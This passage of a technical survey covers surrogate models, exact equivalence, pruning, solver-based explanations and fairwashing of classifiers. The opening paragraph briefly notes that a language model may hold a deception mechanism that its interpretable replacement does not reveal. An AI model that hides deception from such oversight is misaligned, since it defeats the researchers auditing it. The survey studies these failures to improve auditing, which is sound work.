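Later work finds the same problem in larger networks. Researchers often study a language model by replacing some of its layers with sparse networks whose features are easier to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used formal verification to bound how far such replacements can differ from GPT-2 on inputs chosen by an adversary. The differences grew in later layers, arguably until the replacements could no longer be interpreted meaningfully. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based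 Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that replacements for parts of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B lost accuracy on newer text, and lost more on text from other domains or text that an adversary had altered.

These studies concern parts of language models, and none tested exact surrogates for classifiers of tabular data. The same difficulty applies to those surrogates, though, because matching a model on one set of inputs doesn't limit how much they can differ from it on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a safety example: the original model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in its replacement.

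### Choosing a surrogate to hide unfairness

The errors so far were accidents, but a company may also choose a misleading surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

|Pr(output 1 in group A) − Pr(output 1 in group B)|.

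One algorithm searches for short rule lists that agree with the model on most cases but are less unfair, as measured by the difference between groups. On census data about income, with men and women as the groups, the model's unfairness was 0.13. The best rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of cases. On data about reoffending, with race as the sensitive feature, the model's unfairness was 0.17. A rule list that agreed with it on 74.8 per cent of cases had an unfairness of 0.08. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the income model and last for the rule list.

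Testing fidelity on fresh data does not expose a surrogate that understates the model's unfairness. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted simple linear surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness. For every type of model and measure of fairness they tried, fidelity stayed above 92 per cent on the income data, 96 per cent on bank marketing, 81 per cent on reoffending and 90 per cent on credit card defaults. Fidelity was similar for people whose data were not used to fit the surrogate. One surrogate agreed with a neural network on 95 per cent of cases, and with three other models trained for the same task on 93 to 95 per cent.

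Comparing fidelity between groups reveals more. Replacing the model with a surrogate can change the difference between two groups' approval rates by at most the sum of the disagreement rates in those groups, so a surrogate that looks much fairer than the model must often disagree with it in at least one group. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference in fidelity between groups, and that it is impossible to rule out fairwashing completely.

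An exact surrogate gives the model's answer on every row of the dataset, so it reproduces the approval rates, but it can still give a false reason for them. Suppose a bank refuses all foreign applicants and approves everyone else, and in its dataset all foreign applicants rent their homes while everyone else owns one. A tree that tests only for home ownership matches every row but attributes every refusal to renting. An auditor who can query the model could expose this by changing only an applicant's nationality and seeing whether the decision changes.

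The company may also choose which rows the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a carefully selected sample can make a biased model look fair while staying close to the original data. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is an open problem. An auditor should at least choose the rows and fit the surrogate independently.

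### Inputs that cannot occur

Many disagreements may not matter, because many inputs in the feature space are impossible. In their experiments, Koriche and colleagues divided each numerical feature into three bands, made each band a yes-or-no feature, and generated test inputs by drawing all of these independently. A real value falls in exactly one band, but only three of the eight possible combinations meet that condition. For the iris data, which have four numerical features, only about 2 per cent of the test inputs could describe a real flower. The precision error on such a sample, whether low or high, is therefore a poor guide to the error on real flowers.

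Cooper and Amgoud define explanations that ignore impossible inputs. Let C be a set of constraints, such as "only women can be pregnant". A set X is then a weak abductive explanation of v's class c under the constraints when

for every x in F that satisfies C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Over the whole feature space, explaining the output 0 for a man takes two features, "man" and "not pregnant". Under the constraint that men cannot be pregnant, "man" is enough. A surrogate that tests only for gender disagrees with the model only about pregnant men, whom the constraint rules out, so its explanations are true of every possible person.

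Every abductive explanation over the whole feature space contains one that is valid under the constraints. Constraints can therefore shorten explanations, but they also make them harder to compute. For a surrogate tree, the analyst has to check whether any input that satisfies the constraints can reach a leaf of another class. With yes-or-no features, this takes polynomial time for some kinds of constraints, such as sets of Horn clauses ("only women can be pregnant" is a Horn clause), but it is NP-hard for arbitrary constraints. State and colleagues let users express background knowledge as linear constraints and use mixed-integer programming to solve the resulting problems.

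The analyst also has to know which inputs are impossible. Leaving out a true constraint is safe, because an explanation that holds for a set of inputs also holds for any subset of them. But a false constraint rules out inputs that can occur, so the explanation may fail for a real person. The analyst should therefore use only constraints known to be true.

Data alone cannot establish that a combination of values is impossible. If a combination never occurs among 3,000 random applicants, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in at most 0.1 per cent of cases, but that could still be up to a thousand of a bank's million applicants. Even impossible combinations can reach a model through typing errors or deliberate manipulation, and the model will still return an answer.

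The reply fails if an analyst treats every input outside the dataset as impossible. Cooper and Amgoud point out that abductive explanations under this constraint are the dataset-based ones, which can contradict each other on new inputs. In the loan example, applicant e would count as impossible only because the dataset contains no one like them.

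## Matching or explaining the model over its whole feature space

Random tests can disprove an explanation, but they can prove one only when few features are free. An analyst who can read every threshold in a model's trees or every weight in its network can get proofs. One way is to build a surrogate that agrees with the model on every input. Methods that need less computation guarantee agreement only on plausible inputs, or only in one direction. The analyst can also use a solver to explain the model directly, and a developer can deploy a model simple enough to need no surrogate.

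An abductive explanation of an input v applies to v itself, so if the surrogate's explanation of v is true of the model, both give v the same class. A surrogate that has an explanation that is true of the model for every possible input must therefore agree with the model everywhere. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) proves that two classifiers agree on every input exactly when they have the same abductive explanations for every input.

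### Turning an ensemble into one tree

Boosted trees and random forests are ensembles, which classify by a vote among many trees. Three trees with one test each can reproduce the bank's model. The first votes for approval if the applicant has a steady income, the second if the applicant has savings, and the third if the applicant has a guarantor. The income tree has two votes and the others one each, and the bank approves an applicant who gets more than two of the four votes.

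Joining an ensemble's trees end to end, as described earlier for random forests, gives a single tree, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of trees. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to find a "born-again tree", the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. Vidal and Ferry describe the method as dynamic programming over regions of the feature space.

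The thresholds that the ensemble uses divide the feature space into cells. Inputs in the same cell get the same class, because no tree in the ensemble can tell them apart. A region is a box made up of neighbouring cells. Let T(R) be the smallest number of tests that a tree needs to reproduce the ensemble's answers on region R. If every cell in R has the same class, T(R) = 0. Otherwise,

T(R) = 1 + min [T(R₁) + T(R₂)],

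where the minimum runs over all tests that split R into two parts, R₁ and R₂. Many different sequences of tests lead to the same region, so the algorithm stores each result and reuses it.

In the loan example, testing income first leaves one region where everyone is refused, which needs no more tests, and another where savings or a guarantor is enough for approval, which needs two. Counting the first test, the total is three. Testing savings first leaves one region that needs one more test and another that needs two, for a total of four, and the same is true of testing for a guarantor first. The smallest tree therefore starts with income.

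The number of regions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give 3²⁰ regions, or about 3.5 billion, because each feature can be fixed at either value or left free. Ten numerical features with nine thresholds each give about 250 quadrillion. Bounding rules let the algorithm skip regions that cannot lead to a smaller tree, and it finds the smallest tree for many datasets of practical interest.

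Even the smallest matching tree may be too large to use. For example, an ensemble might have 20 trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature, and one tree that always votes for class 1. Its majority vote is 1 when at least ten features are 1. Any single tree that matches this ensemble over the whole feature space has at least 167,960 leaves of class 0 (see the section on decision diagrams), although the ensemble has only 20 tests.

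### Checking whether two classifiers are equivalent

Checking two single trees for equivalence takes polynomial time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compare each leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that has a different class. If the conditions on the two paths are compatible, some input reaches both leaves, and the trees disagree on it. If no pair has compatible conditions, the trees are equivalent. For example, the tree that tests only for income has a leaf that approves everyone with an income. The exact tree for the bank's model has a leaf that refuses applicants with an income but no savings or guarantor. Applicant e meets both conditions, so the two trees are not equivalent.

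In a Python implementation on a laptop, this check took 3.7 seconds for two trees with 1,203 nodes and 401 features, and 469 seconds for two trees with 6,003 nodes and 2,001 features. It cannot show that a surrogate matches a complicated model, because the model would also have to be a tree. But an analyst who refits a surrogate after adding new rows can use the check to see whether any earlier explanations could have changed.

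Checking a tree against an ensemble is much harder, because the ensemble's output depends on a combination of leaves. Vidal and Ferry cite a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that this problem is NP-hard. One way to see why is to turn a logical formula into an ensemble. Each of the formula's m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", becomes a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true, and another m − 1 trees always vote 0. The majority is 1 only if all m clauses are true. If no input satisfies the formula, the ensemble is equivalent to a tree with a single leaf of class 0. A fast way to check even this one-leaf tree against an ensemble, or to find born-again trees, would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

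### Removing trees without changing any answer

Another option is to keep the ensemble but make it smaller. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, remove trees and reweight the rest so that the ensemble still gives the same answer on every input. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Find a set of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that preserves the original answers on a finite list of inputs.
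2. Use a solver to search the whole feature space for inputs on which the new ensemble and the original disagree. Add any that turn up to the list and go back to step 1.

When the solver proves that no disagreement exists, the two ensembles are equivalent. The process resembles adding counterexamples and refitting a surrogate, except that the solver cannot miss an exception the way a random test can. The process always ends because an ensemble divides the feature space into finitely many cells.

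Finding the smallest set of trees is NP-hard, but the method is practical for ensembles of moderate size. On ten datasets, Emine and colleagues started with 50 trees and kept an average of 9 to 35, depending on the dataset. The exact method took between three seconds and 75 minutes. A faster version minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees. It took less than four minutes on each dataset and kept the same number of trees on nine of the ten.

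The smaller ensemble has exactly the same abductive explanations as the original, but it is still an ensemble, so finding them is hard in general. Pruning makes them easier for a solver to find, but it doesn't give the polynomial-time guarantee that a single tree has.

### Compiling a model into a diagram or circuit

An analyst can also compile a model into a decision diagram or a d-DNNF circuit, both of which are easy to explain and can be much smaller than an equivalent tree. Compiling works well for linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, because the diagram tests the features in a fixed order and only needs to track the running total. If each of 20 yes-or-no features has a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, the total can take at most 201 values, so the diagram needs at most 20 × 201 = 4,020 tests, while the truth table has more than a million rows.

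In a naive Bayes classifier, the points are logarithms with many digits, so almost every combination of features can have its own total. The diagram may then grow exponentially. This helps explain why compilation failed for most of the naive Bayes classifiers in the experiments described earlier.

The same approach works for a neural network with one hidden layer, but the diagram must track the running totals of all the hidden neurons at once. With the same 20 features and range of weights, there are up to 8.1 million combinations of totals for three hidden neurons and up to about 10²³ for ten. Better methods can exploit a particular network's structure, but no method can compile every network into a d-DNNF in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is because checking whether a network always outputs 1 is co-NP-hard, while the same check on a d-DNNF takes only polynomial time.

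### Agreement on plausible inputs

Much of the difficulty of exact agreement comes from inputs that nobody will ever submit. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) prunes ensembles as Emine and colleagues do, but its solver searches for disagreements only among plausible inputs.

They score each input by how unusual its combination of feature values is, using a simple statistical model fitted to the data. They then choose a cutoff from a separate sample of n inputs. If the region should miss at most a share α of future inputs, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score in the sample, where

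k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 999 past applicants and α = 5 per cent, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. If the next applicant comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling at or below the cutoff.

For every input in this region, the pruned ensemble provably gives the same answer as the original. In an illustration with two features, matching the original everywhere required 11 of its 30 trees, while matching it on the plausible region required four. Across 12 datasets, the method improved compression by up to 30 per cent over exact pruning, with similar fidelity.

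This is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a dataset. An explanation that holds for the surrogate over the whole feature space also holds for the model on every plausible input that matches the explanation, including inputs that no one has recorded. The analyst can also check whether a particular applicant falls inside the region. But the excluded 5 per cent are the applicants with the most unusual combinations of features, and they could include every member of a small group. The 95 per cent figure also no longer applies if the population of applicants changes.

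Vidal and Ferry note that born-again trees allow a similar compromise. The algorithm can build a tree for a single box in the feature space, or only for regions that contain data.

In *PACE*, Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026) further restrict matching to cases where the original ensemble is confident in its answer. They argue that equally accurate models often disagree about borderline cases, so copying the original there may only preserve an arbitrary choice. Their method also creates new trees that can replace several old ones.

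This restriction makes sense for compressing a model but can be harmful for explaining it. In the loan example, applicant e gets two votes for approval and two against. If the surrogate has to match the model only when the margin is larger than one vote, the tree that tests only for income qualifies, because it is wrong only about e. It gives the same false explanation of h's approval as before, "steady income". Borderline applicants are also among those most likely to ask for a reason.

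### A smaller network with a one-way guarantee

For neural networks, a surrogate can be useful even if it is much less precise than the model, as long as its errors all go in a safe direction. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) build a smaller network by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range of scores instead of a single number, and this range is guaranteed to contain the original network's score.

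A set of features is sufficient for the smaller network if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. The original network's scores lie within these ranges, so the set is sufficient for that network too. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from the merging.

A small example has three features and two classes. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the smaller network gives a range of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2, so these features guarantee class 2. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Merging fewer neurons narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that feature 3 alone guarantees class 2.

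The full method is a version of the deletion algorithm. For each feature, it checks on the smaller network whether the remaining set is enough without that feature. If the check succeeds, it drops the feature. If the check fails, it looks for an input that seems to change the class and runs the original network on it. If the class changes there too, it keeps the feature. Otherwise, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The final explanation is the same one the deletion algorithm would find on the original network.

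The difference from a surrogate fitted to data lies in what connects it to the model. Let f(x) be the original network's scores and f′(x) the smaller network's ranges. The two requirements are:

- *Surrogate fitted to data*: σ(x) = κ(x) for every x in D.
- *Smaller network*: f(x) lies within f′(x) for every x that the explanation covers.

The first does not cover inputs outside D, so the surrogate can accept a false explanation as well as reject a true one. The second covers every relevant input, so the smaller network's only possible error is to reject a true explanation, which makes some explanations longer than necessary until refinement shortens them. Similarly, every explanation that the cautious monotone surrogate gave for a loan approval was also true of the bank's model.

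Bassan and colleagues let the features outside an explanation vary only within a set distance of the input. Their explanation of an image guarantees that the predicted class stays the same if the other pixels change slightly, but not if they take arbitrary values. This guarantee is weaker than that of an abductive explanation over the whole feature space.

They tested the method on three image datasets and compared it with Anchors and with running the deletion algorithm on the full network. The table gives the average time per image and the share of Anchors' explanations that were sufficient.

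| Dataset | Full network | With smaller networks | Anchors | Anchors' explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 208 s | 122 s | 0.6 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1.2 s | 3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 0.1 s | 17% |

The smaller networks cut the time by 36 to 56 per cent, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours. The explanations are also long. When the researchers stopped the search for each digit after 100 seconds, the explanation contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard method.

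### Explaining the model with a solver

A solver can explain an ensemble without a surrogate. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes how this works for boosted trees. Each path through a tree becomes a logical condition, such as "if the age is at least 30 and the income is below 50,000, this tree outputs 1". The model adds up the trees' outputs, and the sign of the total determines the class.

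To test a set of features, the analyst asks the solver for an input that has the same values for those features but gets the other class. If the solver proves that none exists, the set guarantees the class. For applicant h, fixing income and the guarantor guarantees three of the four votes, so the solver finds no exception. Fixing only income guarantees two, and the solver returns applicant e as an exception. The deletion algorithm makes at most n such queries.

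Different models suit different solvers. Vidal and Ferry report that the majority vote in a random forest translates into a purely logical formula, which a SAT solver can handle. Boosted trees have weighted scores, so researchers use MaxSAT, a version of SAT in which the solver also maximises a total.

The pruning results give a rough idea of how long this takes, because the solver there handles a similar problem involving two ensembles at once. On breast cancer data, with ensembles of 50 trees, the faster version of the method by Emine and colleagues took about half a second per round (25 rounds in 13 seconds). On a larger dataset about houses, a round took about six seconds. At those speeds, an explanation with 20 features would take between ten seconds and two minutes. Akkerman and colleagues use a different type of solver and report finding disagreements several orders of magnitude faster.

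Vidal and Ferry also cite estimates that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. This supports Marques-Silva's point that a problem can be hard in theory and still manageable in practice, and it is a good reason to try a solver before fitting a surrogate to a forest or boosted trees. The case is weaker for neural networks because, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge, verification tools still cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

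Chagas and colleagues point out that a correct explanation of a very confident decision may also cover inputs that the model barely puts in the same class. They convert a boosted model's total score S into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 5 means 99.3 per cent confidence in the positive class and a score of 0 means 50 per cent. They let the user set a minimum confidence that every input matching the explanation must reach. In their experiments, this made explanations only slightly longer.

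### Deploying a model that needs no surrogate

A developer can avoid the problem by using the simple classifier to make the decisions. If a bank deploys its surrogate tree, the tree becomes the model, and all its explanations are exact. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that inherently interpretable models are preferable for high-stakes decisions whenever possible. Part of the argument, as Vidal and Ferry summarise it, is that an approximate surrogate adds opacity and possible error to a model that was already hard to understand. The Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well, supports this view because some of those models may be simple.

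One reply is that simple models can be less accurate. Vidal and Ferry write that single decision trees rarely compete with ensembles on complex tasks, even when a solver finds the best possible tree. But the loss of accuracy can be small. In TREPAN's heart disease experiment and in the drone simulations, the trees did only a few percentage points worse than the networks. Whether a few points justify an opaque model depends on how harmful an error would be and how much people need to know the reason for a decision.

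Marques-Silva makes a different objection, that even so-called interpretable models need formal explanations because the paths of decision trees contain redundant conditions. He also questions how useful it is to search for optimal interpretable models. But the deletion algorithm removes the redundant conditions, so they are no argument against deploying a tree.

Hybrid models are a compromise in which a simple component classifies the inputs in one region of the feature space and a black box classifies the rest. Developers can add the simple component to an existing black box, or fit the simple component first and then train a black box for the remaining inputs. Vidal and Ferry define a hybrid model's transparency as the share of inputs that the simple component classifies.

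The bank could, for example, use a fixed rule to refuse everyone without a steady income and use a black box for everyone else. "No steady income" would then exactly explain every refusal under the rule. In general, such an explanation has to guarantee both that the simple component handles the case and that it produces the decision being explained. Applicants with a steady income would still need an explanation of the black box, and their cases may be the hardest to understand.

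An outside auditor usually cannot change the model, so these options are mainly for developers and for regulators who can set requirements for them.

### What European law asks for

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

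Although the case was not about surrogates, the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a surrogate that matches the model only on a dataset, because its explanation may describe a rule that the company never used. An equivalent surrogate is more likely to meet this standard, since every reason derived from it is also true of the model. Contrastive explanations fit the court's suggestion most closely, and a single query to the model can confirm that a proposed change would have altered the decision.

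The ruling also affects who can use the exact methods, because they need access to the model's internals. A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

| Option | Access needed | What holds for the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to a dataset | the model's answers on the rows | agreement on the rows | polynomial time |
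| Equivalent single tree | full model | all explanations | NP-hard to find, and the tree may be enormous |
| Pruned ensemble with identical answers | full model | all explanations | NP-hard to minimise, and explanations still need a solver |
| Compiled diagram or circuit | full model | all explanations | exponential in the worst case |
| Pruned ensemble that agrees on plausible inputs | full model and typical inputs | explanations hold for plausible inputs | repeated solver calls, and explanations still need a solver |
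| Smaller network with a one-way guarantee | full network | explanations hold near the input | from two minutes to almost three hours per image in tests |
| Solver applied to the model | full model | all explanations | up to n solver calls, each hard in the worst case |
| Hybrid model | power to change the model | exact explanations where the simple part decides | the black box still decides the other cases |
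| Interpretable model | power to replace the model | all explanations | polynomial time for families such as trees, with a possible loss of accuracy |
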